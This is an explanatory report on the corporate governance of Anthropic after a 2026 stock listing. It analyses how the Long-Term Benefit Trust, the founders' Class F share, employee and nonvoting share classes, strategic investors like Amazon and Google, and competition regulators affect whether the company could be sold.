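Under the old rules, selling Anthropic against the trustees' wishes would have been much harder than selling an ordinary PBC, which takes only a bare majority of the votes. A bare majority would still have been enough if the directors supported the sale. But if the trustees had filled the board with opponents of the sale, investors would first have needed up to 85% of the votes to remove the Trust.

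### Was the Trust powerless?

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, published by AI Lab Watch in 2024, Stein-Perlman argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had kept the details secret. He wrote that the company had not shown that the Trust could "actually do anything that stockholders don't like".

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to calling the Trust "powerless". He argued that a power can exist despite legal and political limits on it. The American president can veto laws even though Congress can sometimes override the veto. He would have called the Trust powerless if a simple majority of stockholders could easily defeat it, and he put the chance of that below 5%.

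The two sides also disagreed about what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The critics thought the nonprofit's board had a formal right to dismiss Sam Altman but was powerless in practice. The commenter thought the dismissal could have succeeded under slightly different circumstances. He pointed out that during the crisis, prediction markets often gave Altman less than a 50% chance of a quick return. Another participant replied that these odds might only reflect how little the public knew, since the board could have been bound to fail for reasons outsiders couldn't see.

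Stein-Perlman softened his view after reading the charter. He wrote that finding no serious defect was "a small positive update", and he later tentatively called the amendment thresholds "super reasonable". He still wanted Anthropic to publish the Trust Agreement, or at least let an outsider read it and say whether it was concerning.

Anthropic and its lawyers defended the failsafe as a way to correct mistakes. Morley and colleagues wrote that it protected stockholders from the trustees' actions, and that the required majority grew because commitment would become more necessary as the technology became more powerful. Fried considers the investors' power the best feature of the design. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, quotes him saying that this power restrains the trustees "because they don't want to be thrown out". Fried expects the trustees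 to push the company in a certain direction and back off if investors really object.

Fried and the critics largely agree about how the Trust would behave, but disagree about whether that is good. Fried wants guardians who cannot ruin a company, while the critics want guardians who can resist investors when a great deal of money is at stake, most clearly in a sale. Every stockholder receives the premium, so even 85% support might be achievable at a high enough price. On the published thresholds, "powerless" was too strong a word, because an ordinary majority was not enough to override the Trust, but the Trust was weakest against a proposal that nearly all investors and founders wanted.

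The listing has replaced these thresholds with rules that give the founders and employees the main role.

### If the Trust's directors want to sell

If the trustees opposed a sale, the directors they elected would not have to vote against it. Under Delaware law, directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders as a whole, whichever stockholders elected them. A director elected by the Trust must balance the same three interests as any other director of a PBC. If she voted against a merger only because the trustees told her to, she would be neglecting her duty to decide for herself.

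Anthropic designed the Trust expecting the board to keep making the important decisions, and said only that most directors would have "accountability to the Trust as well as to stockholders". A director who wants to keep her seat has a reason to listen to the trustees. That reason is weaker in a sale, because the buyer will probably replace the whole board.

Directors and trustees could also disagree in good faith. Suppose Anthropic is short of money for computing power, and a large technology company offers a high price and promises to continue Anthropic's safety research. The directors may think a well-funded Anthropic inside a larger company would do more good than a weak independent one. The trustees may distrust the promise. Both groups are weighing the same interests, and the safe harbour in section 365(b) would probably protect the directors' choice.

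A high price would also put pressure on them. HeadTopics reports that Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, compared their position to that of Twitter's directors, who had to choose between selling to Elon Musk at a high price and resisting him. Gadinis suggested that if Twitter had been a PBC, its directors might have had to consider more than stockholder value.

The trustees could respond by removing the directors they had elected and appointing others. They could choose people who had already criticised the buyer, but could not safely make them promise to vote against the sale, since the new directors would also have to exercise their own judgment. The Trust would need to find suitable candidates quickly. It has taken months to fill seats in the past, though it faced no urgent deal then.

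Under the arrangement at the listing, even replacing directors quickly might not be enough to stop a sale. Suppose a merger has the support of the three directors elected by other stockholders, the director in the shared seat, and two of the three directors whom the Trust elects alone. The board then favours the merger by six votes to one. If the trustees replace their two directors who support the merger with opponents, it still has a majority of four to three. To stop the sale, the trustees must persuade the director in the shared seat or get the nominating committee to agree to remove that director. If the founders control the committee and want to sell, it will presumably refuse.

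The result would be different if Anthropic's rules required more than a simple majority of directors to approve a merger. Gioino reports that certain board decisions needed a supermajority before the listing, but does not say whether a merger was one of them. If a merger needed approval from 75% of a seven-member board, it would take six votes, and any two of the Trust's three directors could block it.

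The trustees would also have to act before Anthropic signed the merger agreement. Directors who joined later could end the agreement only on its own terms, and Delaware lets a company promise to hold the stockholder vote even if its board no longer supports the deal. The trustees could still resign in protest, which might worry employees and regulators, but by then stockholders would decide, and the Trust would probably have no vote.

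## Who would have to agree to a sale of Anthropic now?

Under the rules Anthropic adopted for its listing, a sale normally needs approval from the board, where the Trust fills most of the seats, and then from the co-founders, who control the stockholder vote. The co-founders may also be able to override the Trust with the help of employees, which would let them sell the company against the trustees' wishes.

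The co-founders' control of the vote was a late addition. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), in which a deal lawyer compares the seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus, reports that the first draft had no founder share. Under that draft, the Trust's directors would have decided whether to propose a merger, and ordinary stockholders would have voted on it.

### The five classes of stock

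| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and other stockholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
| F | Founder LLC, which holds the only share | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly strategic investors, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
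| T | The Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes the Class T directors, who are a majority of the board | No |

General matters are those the stockholders vote on together. They include electing the directors whom the Trust does not choose, and should include mergers.

Only Class A shares trade on the stock market. Class N shares turn into Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a bidder who bought them would gain votes the seller never had. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company.

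According to thezvi, employees receive Class E stock almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. It has no effect on an ordinary vote, but it matters for the possible override of the Trust.

### How one share carries 50.1% of the vote

The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, explains that the charter sets its weight afresh on the record date for each vote, so that it always equals 50.1% of the total. If the Class A shares carry A votes, the Class F share carries:

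A × 0.501 ÷ 0.499

With 10 billion Class A votes, the Class F share counts as about 10.04 billion votes, out of a total of about 20.04 billion. If Anthropic then issued another 2 billion Class A shares, the Class F share would count as about 12.05 billion. So neither a bidder who buys and converts Class N shares nor the company issuing stock can dilute the founders' voting power.

A merger needs a majority of all outstanding votes, or just over 10.02 billion in this example. Founder LLC has enough votes to approve or block a merger by itself, however the Class A holders vote.

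The co-founders also own Class A shares, which they can vote separately and as each of them likes. Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*, a Russian news report, puts their combined holding after the offering at about 22% of Class A. Added to the Class F share, that would give them about 61% of the vote if they all voted the same way. (The report gives a combined figure of 51.1%, which is too low to fit its own 22%.)

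The co-founders could give away most of their shares and still keep control. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, and Lichtenberg writes that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F vote. If all seven gave away 98%, they would keep about 34 million of the 1.7 billion shares they held in September 2026 and would still decide most stockholder votes.

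Founders in that position would gain little from a takeover premium. They could therefore refuse a high offer that they thought dangerous, as the structure is meant to allow. They could also accept a low offer from a buyer they admired, because most of the loss would fall on other stockholders.

### Voting inside Founder LLC

Founder LLC has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann is not a member, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, although he has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and people often call him a co-founder.

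Each founder who remains in Founder LLC has one vote on how it uses the Class F share, and a majority normally decides. Four of the seven founders can therefore direct 50.1% of Anthropic's votes, and Dario Amodei cannot do so alone. Libnanews reports that some decisions need a higher threshold, but it is unconfirmed whether a merger is one of them. If a merger needed six of the seven votes, for example, any two founders could keep the group from voting for a sale.

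The number of members needed for a majority falls as founders leave, from three of five to two of three. If the ordinary majority rule still applied when only three members remained, two people could decide the stockholder vote on a merger.

When the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportion as Class A holders' votes, provided that enough founders or stockholders take part to meet a quorum. The deal lawyer at Legal 500 had not expected a company to let the public break a tie among its founders.

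This rule can change the result of a close vote. Suppose holders of 4.5 billion Class A shares vote for a merger, holders of 2.5 billion vote against, and holders of the other 3 billion do not vote. In a company with only Class A stock, the merger would fail with 45% of the outstanding votes. At Anthropic, a deadlocked Class F share would add about 6.45 billion votes to the yes side, because about 64% of the votes cast were in favour, and the merger would pass with nearly 55% of the total.

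Deadlock seems unlikely while the present group stays together. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that the seven have remained united since they left OpenAI in 2020. But they have not publicly faced an offer for the company under these rules, and a very large one could divide them.

### A friendly merger

Suppose a large technology company offers to buy Anthropic, and both the founders and the Trust are open to the idea.

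The board votes first. Founder LLC has enough votes to elect the three directors whom stockholders choose. The Trust alone elects three others, and filling the shared seventh seat also requires the nominating committee's consent. If all seven directors take part and a simple majority is enough, approval takes four votes. The founders' three directors would then need at least one of the other four to vote with them.

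If the trustees dislike the terms, they can act at this stage. Lichtenberg lists four trustees in office and one vacancy, so three trustees could presumably decide to replace a director.

After the board approves the agreement, Anthropic sends it to stockholders. If four founders agree to support it and Founder LLC votes yes, that is enough for stockholder approval. The Trust and Class N holders have no vote at this stage. Class E holders vote only on limited matters, and it is unconfirmed whether these include a merger. Public investors can ask a court to appraise their shares, but their votes can't change the outcome.

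Because a merger needs both approvals, either side can block it. The four directors on the Trust's side could approve a merger without the founders' directors' support, but Founder LLC could then vote it down.

A sale of substantially all of Anthropic's assets would go through the same two stages. A smaller sale would need only the board's approval, even if it included an important model, but the Trust may hear about such a sale in advance. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, describes the charter in force just before the listing, which required Anthropic to notify the Trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. Whether the new charter kept this requirement is unconfirmed.

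Under the older charter, according to loops, the chief executive could break a tied board vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. A vacancy had left the board split three to three, so the Trust's directors could not have blocked a merger that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, supported.

If the new charter has the same rule, any vacancy among the Trust's four seats would let the founders' three directors approve a merger on a tied vote, because Amodei would have the casting vote. A buyer's offer of a job or special payment might give him a conflict of interest, and he would then lose the casting vote.

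The same post makes Kingston's guess that Daniela Amodei counted toward the Trust's majority less likely, because it lists her and her brother as the directors elected by common stockholders. By elimination, loops infers that the Trust had appointed Chris Liddell.

### A hostile offer for every Class A share

Suppose the board and the founders refuse to sell, and the bidder makes a tender offer to all Class A holders. Everyone accepts except the founders.

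In the example with 10 billion Class A shares, the bidder buys 7.8 billion. That gives it 78% of Class A but only about 39% of the total vote. Even if the founders sold their Class A shares too, the bidder would have only 49.9% of the vote.

The bidder, having bought most of Anthropic's publicly traded stock, then runs a proxy contest. Founder LLC outvotes it for the three seats that stockholders fill, and the Trust fills the others, so the bidder gains no directors. It can't complete a merger either, because that would need approval from a board it does not control and then from Founder LLC.

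The three-year wait under section 203 would be another obstacle if Anthropic has not opted out. The bidder would reach the 15% threshold once it owned about 30% of Class A. It could not use the 85% exception, because all the Class A shares together carry less than half the vote.

The tie-breaker could let a bidder with most of the Class A stock win the three stockholder seats without the support of four founders, as long as four did not unite against it. If three founders wanted to accept, three wanted to refuse and one abstained, the Class F votes would follow the split in Class A, where the bidder has 78%, and the bidder would win the seats easily.

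The bidder would still have only three of the seven directors, one short of a majority. If the director in the shared seat also favoured the deal, the board could approve a merger by four votes to three. The founders would then vote again. If they were still deadlocked, the bidder's own shares would determine how Founder LLC voted.

This would take an unusual series of events. The trustees can only keep their three directors opposed and try to persuade the fourth, so the Trust would be a weaker barrier than its majority of seats suggests, and weaker than the need for four founders to agree.

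### A sale the founders want and the Trust opposes

The founders have two possible ways to sell Anthropic over the Trust's objection.

The simpler route is to win over the director in the shared seat. That director and the founders' three directors could approve the merger by four votes to three, and Founder LLC would then carry the stockholder vote. The trustees could not remove the director in the shared seat by themselves. This route does not require overriding the Trust, but it fails if that director agrees with the trustees or if Anthropic's rules require more than a simple majority of the board.

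The founders would then have to overrule the Trust or end its rights. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, they can overrule it "with the employees", so the founders' Class F votes and the employees' Class E votes would both count. Libnanews mentions that Class T stock has its own conditions for amendment, which fits that reading but doesn't confirm it. It remains unconfirmed how large a majority the founders and employees would need, whether the two classes would vote separately, and whether they could abolish the Trust's rights or only reverse particular decisions.

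An ordinary charter amendment would probably not work. Under section 242, the board has to propose an amendment before stockholders can vote on it, and directors loyal to the Trust would have a majority in this scenario. The Trust also holds the only Class T share, so it could vote no in the separate class vote that section 242 gives it.

An override that works without the Trust's consent would therefore have to exist already, in one of two places.

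- The terms of the Class T stock could provide for it. Delaware lets a charter make a share's rights depend on an outside event, so the charter could say that the share loses its powers once the other classes have voted to end them.
- The Trust Agreement could let the founders and employees replace the trustees or change their powers. The Class T share would survive, but friendlier trustees would then control it.

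The older charter suggests the second possibility because, according to loops, it gave other stockholders no way to override the Trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required supermajorities of several other classes and the Trust's own consent. He concluded that any means of dismantling the Trust had to be in the Trust Agreement, which was not public. But he was describing a charter that Anthropic expected to replace, and the new one could have moved the override into the terms of the stock.

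The Voting Agreement could also limit the trustees. The charter referred to it and implied that the Trust was a party. The agreement was not public either, so loops could not rule out that it required the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

If the founders and employees can end the Class T rights, a sale might go as follows:

1. At least four founders agree to the sale, or more if Founder LLC has a higher threshold for this decision.
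2. Enough Class E holders support ending the Trust's rights.
3. The Trust's seats become ordinary seats, and Founder LLC uses its 50.1% to fill them.
4. The new board approves the merger agreement.
5. Founder LLC votes for the merger.

The third step is an inference. Lichtenberg reports that the Class F share votes on every director the Trust doesn't pick, so if the Trust picked none, the founders would presumably elect the whole board. The people with the power to end the Trust's rights would therefore gain the most from doing so.

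Employees would be the main check on the founders in this sequence, but their power would depend on how the votes were counted. If Class E had to approve the change separately, a majority of its votes could block it, or possibly a minority if the approval threshold were high. If Anthropic counted the two classes' votes together, the founders might need only a few employees to vote with them.

Tying Class E votes to pledged shares could make employees more independent. They will not personally receive the premium on shares they have promised to charity, and people who give away more of their stock may care more about the mission. But their charities would receive the premium, so employees would face the same temptation as the OpenAI Foundation to accept a higher price and fund more good causes. Employees may also follow their leaders, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff did in November 2023.

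An override of this kind would make the Trust weaker against the founders, but stronger against everyone else, than it was under the rules before 2026. Those rules let large majorities of the founders and investors change the Trust together. If founders and employees now hold this power, outside investors cannot remove the Trust to force through a sale that the founders oppose, but the founders may no longer need any investor's support to remove it.

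Legal 500 describes the structure as a double constraint, because "the trust picks the board, and the founders carry the vote." That is accurate for a friendly merger, but when the founders want a sale, it is accurate only if the override is hard to use.

### When the founders leave

The Class F share has no expiry date, but it ends after most of the founders have gone. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition period begins if fewer than three eligible founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days. Anthropic then redeems the Class F and Class E shares without payment. Libnanews reports that other events can also end the arrangement, including the dissolution of Founder LLC.

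Suppose a fifth founder leaves on 1 January 2030 and two remain. The 90 days would end around 1 April 2030, and the 450 days that follow would end in late June 2031. If the Class F share keeps its votes until Anthropic redeems it, one or two founders could hold a majority of the stockholder vote for almost 18 months. A buyer would have a reason to approach them then, because afterward it would need the support of public investors.

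Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders decide mergers and elect the three directors the founders used to choose. The Trust keeps its seats. If overriding the Trust requires Class F and Class E votes, it may be safer than before, because nobody will hold those votes. But the charter may instead give Class A holders the power to override it.

The board also becomes staggered at that point. KSL reports that it will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Stockholders would vote on only one group each year. With seven directors, the groups would probably have two, two and three members.

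If each group contained one of the three seats that stockholders fill, a hostile bidder who bought most of the Class A stock could win only one seat at each annual meeting. After winning all three, it would still face the four directors on the Trust's side.

Staggering the board might also weaken the Trust. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove a director from a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, and disagreement about a merger would not normally qualify. Unless Anthropic's charter makes an exception for the Class T directors, the trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace a director who favoured a sale. Until the board is staggered, they can presumably replace three of their directors at any time.

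### If the Class T share ends or changes hands

Anthropic's filing also covers the possibility that the Class T stock ends or that someone not bound by the mission acquires it. In either case, according to KSL, directors would still have to follow the charter's "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose." Anthropic explained that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change."

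This keeps the directors' balancing duty in place, but that duty would do little to stop a sale, because *Drakes Landing* gives directors wide discretion. A buyer who acquired the Class T share could choose most of the directors, subject to any special rules for the shared seat.

If the Class T share ended while Founder LLC still held its 50.1%, the founders would presumably control both stages of a sale. If both special shares had ended, Anthropic would be an ordinary listed PBC with a staggered board. A bidder with a majority of the Class A stock could then win at least four of the seven seats over two annual meetings and approve its own merger with Anthropic, subject to the waiting period in section 203.

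## Do the stakes of Microsoft, Amazon and Google make a takeover harder?

The technology companies that have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic make it harder for an outsider to take over either one, mainly through their contracts. None of them can choose a director at either company, and the stock that Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic generally carries no vote. They are strategic investors, meaning each is also a supplier, customer or rival of the company it has invested in. They are also among the few businesses rich enough to attempt a takeover themselves.

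### What each investor holds

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November 2026. The two largest strategic stakes in the final prospectus belong to Amazon, with 1.94 billion shares worth about $161 billion at the offering price, and Google, with 1.77 billion worth about $147 billion (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

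Seven companies agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's nonvoting Class N stock alongside its public offering. Google and Nvidia took about $10 billion each, according to the investment site Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). That leaves about $6 billion for Microsoft and four chip companies. Microsoft's and Nvidia's total stakes are not public, because Anthropic did not name most holders with less than 5%.

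Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI at the recapitalization of October 2025, according to OpenAI's description of its structure. If all of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2026 bought new shares, Microsoft's stake has fallen to about 23%. The figures for Amazon's and Nvidia's stakes in OpenAI are also estimates. Each is the amount the company promised in February 2026 to invest, divided by OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, and is correct only if the company pays in full.

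| Investor | Stake and date | Vote | Board or observer seat | Known cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft in OpenAI | About 27% (October 2025), perhaps 23% (March 2026) | Cannot elect a director | None; gave up an observer seat in July 2024 | None |
| SoftBank in OpenAI | About 13%, counting money promised in February 2026 | Cannot elect a director | None known | None |
| Amazon in OpenAI | Up to 5.9% (promised February 2026) | Cannot elect a director | None known | None |
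| Nvidia in OpenAI | About 3.5% (promised February 2026) | Cannot elect a director | None known | None |
| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.6% (November 2026) | None on general matters | None known | 12%, on converting its notes |
| Google in Anthropic | 13.4% (November 2026) | None on general matters | None known | 14.99% |
| Nvidia in Anthropic | Under 5%, including 0.9% bought in November 2026 | None on the shares bought in November | None known | None |
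| Microsoft in Anthropic | Under 5% (November 2026) | None on the shares bought in November | None known | None |

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia appear in both halves of the table, so they would own part of both companies if OpenAI and Anthropic revived the 2023 merger idea.

### How much Microsoft's vote is worth at OpenAI

Microsoft cannot elect directors at OpenAI, but it can still vote on a merger if its shares carry ordinary voting rights. Its 23% would not be enough to stop one alone. Voting together, Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia would have about 45%, which is short of a majority but probably enough to defeat a merger, because unvoted shares count against it.

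Microsoft has more weight in a vote to remove directors, which takes two-thirds of the stock. If the rule is read to exclude the Foundation's ordinary shares, holders of just over a third of the rest can block a removal. Microsoft has about 30% of those shares, so it would need only one more investor with a stake the size of Nvidia's to protect directors who opposed someone else's bid. It could also decline to protect them if it preferred the bidder.

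### Why a nonvoting stake holds back its owner

Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic, and Google about $33 billion, including its purchase at the listing. Their Class N shares gain a vote only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon cannot convert its shares and vote them itself. With ordinary stock, the two companies could already be building a voting bloc.

Lichtenberg compares this to Microsoft's rescue of Apple in 1997 through the purchase of $150 million of nonvoting Apple stock. Apple took a rival's money without giving the rival a say in how Apple was run. Anthropic has done the same on a much larger scale.

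Class N holders do vote where Delaware law requires it, for example under section 242 on a charter amendment that would harm their class. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* puts Amazon's share of Class N at 33.9% and Google's at 31.6%, based on figures from just before Anthropic priced its IPO. Together they could block an amendment that stripped Class N holders of dividends, but neither could alone. Section 242 would not normally give them a vote on a merger, for the reasons the Delaware courts gave in *Warner*.

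Microsoft, Amazon and Google could still make a cash merger more expensive by asking a court to appraise their shares, unless they have given up that right by contract. A buyer that offered too little could face a claim from Amazon over a holding worth $161 billion.

### Who could gather votes by buying Class N shares

An outside bidder could buy the strategic investors' stakes and receive voting stock. Financer puts the total of Class A and Class N shares at 13.22 billion after the listing. With the percentages in Asianet Newsable, that implies about 7.57 billion Class A and 5.65 billion Class N shares.

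If a bidder buys x Class N shares, the number of Class A shares rises to 7.57 billion + x, and the bidder holds x ÷ (7.57 billion + x) of Class A. Class A as a whole has 49.9% of the general vote.

| What the bidder buys | Cost at $83 a share | Share of Class A | Share of the general vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon's current shares | $161 billion | 20.4% | 10.2% |
| Amazon's shares, after Amazon converts all its notes | $289 billion | 31.5% | 15.7% |
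| Amazon's and Google's current shares | $308 billion | 32.9% | 16.4% |
| All Class N shares | $469 billion | 42.7% | 21.3% |
| Every share except the founders' | $959 billion | About 87% | About 44% |

None of these purchases gives the bidder a majority while the Class F share exists. Buying both Amazon's and Google's stakes would take the bidder past the 15% threshold that triggers the three-year wait under section 203, if that section applies to Anthropic.

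The purchases matter more if the founders are deadlocked. They matter most after the Class F share ends, because the bidder's percentage of Class A would then equal its percentage of the whole vote.

At that point the nonvoting stakes could make a takeover easier, because the strategic investors could not use them to vote against a bidder. Suppose the number of shares has not changed and Amazon, Google and the other Class N holders keep their stock. A bidder would need just over half of the 7.57 billion Class A shares, or about 3.79 billion, which would cost about $314 billion at the offering price. If every share could vote, the bidder would need about 6.61 billion shares, which would cost about $549 billion.

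One holder of Class N stock might also sell to another. Press descriptions of the rule suggest that if Amazon sold its shares to Microsoft, which is not its affiliate, Microsoft would receive voting stock. A careful drafter would have kept shares nonvoting in transfers between strategic investors, but whether Anthropic's charter does this is unconfirmed.

A large sale is unlikely in the immediate future. Nearly all of Anthropic's existing stockholders agreed to limits on selling, which end in stages. Financer reports that the last of these limits could run until 18 November 2027. The limits don't apply to shares from the private placement, but securities law restricts the resale of those shares.

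### Do the caps on Google and Amazon survive the listing?

In March 2025 *The New York Times* obtained documents from a lawsuit showing that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, as Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic* reports. The documents also showed that Google could own no more than 15% and had no votes, board seats or observer rights.

The filings for the listing contain a nearly identical cap. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) puts it at 14.99% and says Google has not reached it. Google's stake has therefore stayed close to the limit for more than a year and a half, even though it invested another $10 billion at the listing.

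Under Google's purchase agreement, if the full purchase had taken Google above the contractual limit, Anthropic would have issued fewer shares and put the rest of the money into a rollover note, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). So the limit applies to how many shares Google owns, but not to how much money it can put into Anthropic. If Google measures its stake against the shares now outstanding, it could still receive about 250 million new shares, worth about $21 billion at the offering price.

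Amazon invested in Anthropic mostly through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a fixed price, in this case about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year. Its cap instead limits conversion, which is allowed only while Amazon's stake is at or below 12%. Converting all the notes would give it about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of Anthropic.

Amazon's 14.6% stake may still fit under the 12% cap if the cap is based on a larger share count that includes stock promised to employees and others. On Financer's fully diluted count of about 18.14 billion shares, Amazon has 10.7%.

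Amazon could apparently also waive its cap, since Infobae quotes the filing as stating that the company "has elected not to waive" it. Clubic, relaying Bloomberg, adds that Amazon has promised to keep the cap, but how long that promise lasts is unconfirmed. A limit that Amazon can lift protects Anthropic less than one that needs Anthropic's consent. Even at 23.6%, Amazon would have no vote on a merger, but it would have many more shares to sell to a bidder who could vote.

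### Influence through contracts

Anthropic depends on these investors in ways that their votes do not show. It has promised to buy computing capacity from all three, and must pay Google and Amazon a minimum even if it does not use what it has ordered.

| Supplier | Minimum commitment | Period | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | About $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
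| Amazon | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11 billion |
| Microsoft | $47.2 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $7.1 billion |

The three minimums total $278.5 billion, about 31% of the $900.9 billion that Financer gives for all of Anthropic's committed spending. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offering price, counting only outstanding shares. A buyer would normally take on the spending commitments. If the buyer merged a subsidiary into Anthropic, Anthropic would survive as a legal entity and its contracts would continue, unless they let the supplier end them after a change of control.

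This puts off some bidders more than others. A technology company with its own data centres would have to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft for capacity it might not want. If Google bought Anthropic, it would owe $121.3 billion of the total to itself and $157.2 billion to Amazon and Microsoft. The suppliers can therefore afford to pay more for Anthropic than an equally rich outsider could.

The same companies also sell Claude. Lichtenberg reports that customers buying through the three companies' cloud marketplaces supplied roughly 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023. That is nearly $15 billion of about $33.3 billion. The marketplaces bill the customers, keep a fee and pass on the rest. In the prospectus, Anthropic acknowledges that this gives the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". It also warns that they may put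 their own computing needs, and those of competitors they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's.

Amazon or Google could make a takeover of Anthropic risky without voting against it. A chip company with no cloud business, for example, would have to consider whether the two companies would still promote Claude to their customers and deliver new chips on time after the takeover. But they would also have reasons to keep cooperating, because they earn fees on sales of Claude and Anthropic's computing contracts are among their largest.

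Their shares give them another reason not to resist a bid. If the chip company paid 30% more than the offering price, Amazon would gain about $48 billion on its current stake. Amazon might prefer the money to a long dispute with the new owner of one of its biggest customers. A bid from Google would be harder for Amazon to accept, because it would put Anthropic under the control of Amazon's main rival in cloud services and AI models.

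### What Microsoft's agreement does for OpenAI

OpenAI has made similar commitments to its investors. In October 2025 it agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. The next month it agreed to spend $38 billion with Amazon, and in February 2026 it added $100 billion to that as part of the deal in which Amazon invested.

Microsoft also has a contractual right, under the October 2025 agreement, to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that OpenAI builds after reaching artificial general intelligence. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's new computing contracts first. In April 2026 the two companies made the licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell its products through other clouds. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030.

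For several years, a buyer of OpenAI would therefore not have exclusive use of its models. That matters most to a buyer that wants the technology for itself. If Google paid several hundred billion dollars for OpenAI, it would own models that Microsoft could keep offering to Google's customers. A financial investor who planned to leave the business unchanged would lose much less.

The licence also weakens Microsoft's own reason to bid. Microsoft can already use the models without paying for the company, persuading the Foundation or defending an acquisition before competition authorities. Its reason to bid will grow stronger as the licence nears its end in 2032, unless the two companies extend it. The full agreement is not public, and it is unconfirmed whether Microsoft could object to a sale of OpenAI or end the agreement if one happened.

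### What the competition authorities decided

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the United Kingdom, examined three of these partnerships in 2024 and 2025 but did not open a full merger investigation into any of them. Its reviews ended at the first question, whether each partnership counted as a merger under British law, so it did not assess whether they harmed competition.

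That test has two parts. The first is whether one company has gained enough control over another. British law recognises three levels of control:

- Material influence is the ability to affect a company's commercial policy, which an investor can have without a majority of the votes and sometimes without any.
- De facto control is the ability to decide that policy in practice.
- A controlling interest normally means more than half of the votes.

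Reaching any level, or moving up from one to the next, can count as a merger. The second part concerns size. At the time of the Anthropic decisions, the target needed more than £70 million in UK turnover, or the two companies together needed to supply at least 25% of some product or service there.

| Partnership | Date of decision | Why the CMA did not go further |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Anthropic's British turnover was too small, and the companies did not meet the share test |
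| Google and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Microsoft had material influence from 2019 but had not moved up to de facto control |

The CMA's Amazon decision gives Amazon little protection today, because it depended on Anthropic being small. The turnover threshold for review rose to £100 million (roughly $130 million) in January 2025, but Anthropic would exceed it if just 0.4% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 came from British customers. If Amazon now gained material influence over Anthropic, the CMA could probably review the deal.

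The Google decision is more useful to investors because the CMA looked at Google's supply and distribution arrangements as well as its shares, and still did not find material influence. But Anthropic's commitments to Google are much larger than they were in 2024. The 2026 prospectus shows $121.3 billion of guaranteed payments to Google, so the CMA might reach a different conclusion about a new deal between them.

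The CMA considered Microsoft's role in Sam Altman's return as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, when Microsoft had no board seat. It took nearly 15 months to conclude that Microsoft did not control OpenAI's policy. Meanwhile, the two companies reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for computing, which counted against a finding of control. Buying OpenAI outright would clearly move Microsoft up a level of control, so the 2025 decision would not help it.

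The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law along with the Department of Justice, has made fewer decisions. It began an inquiry into the same three partnerships in January 2024, and its staff published a report a year later. According to the report, the cloud companies had received equity, shares of revenue, some consultation and control rights, and commitments by the AI companies to spend much of the investment on the investors' clouds. The staff identified three possible harms: other AI companies might struggle to get computing power and skilled workers, OpenAI and Anthropic might find it costly to change suppliers, and the investors might learn sensitive information about the two companies.

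The staff did not conclude that any partnership broke the law, and the report required no changes to contracts. Still, the report would be a convenient starting point for a government lawyer challenging a takeover by one of the investors. Lichtenberg reports that Lina Khan, who led the FTC when it opened the inquiry, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

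### When an investor has to notify the government

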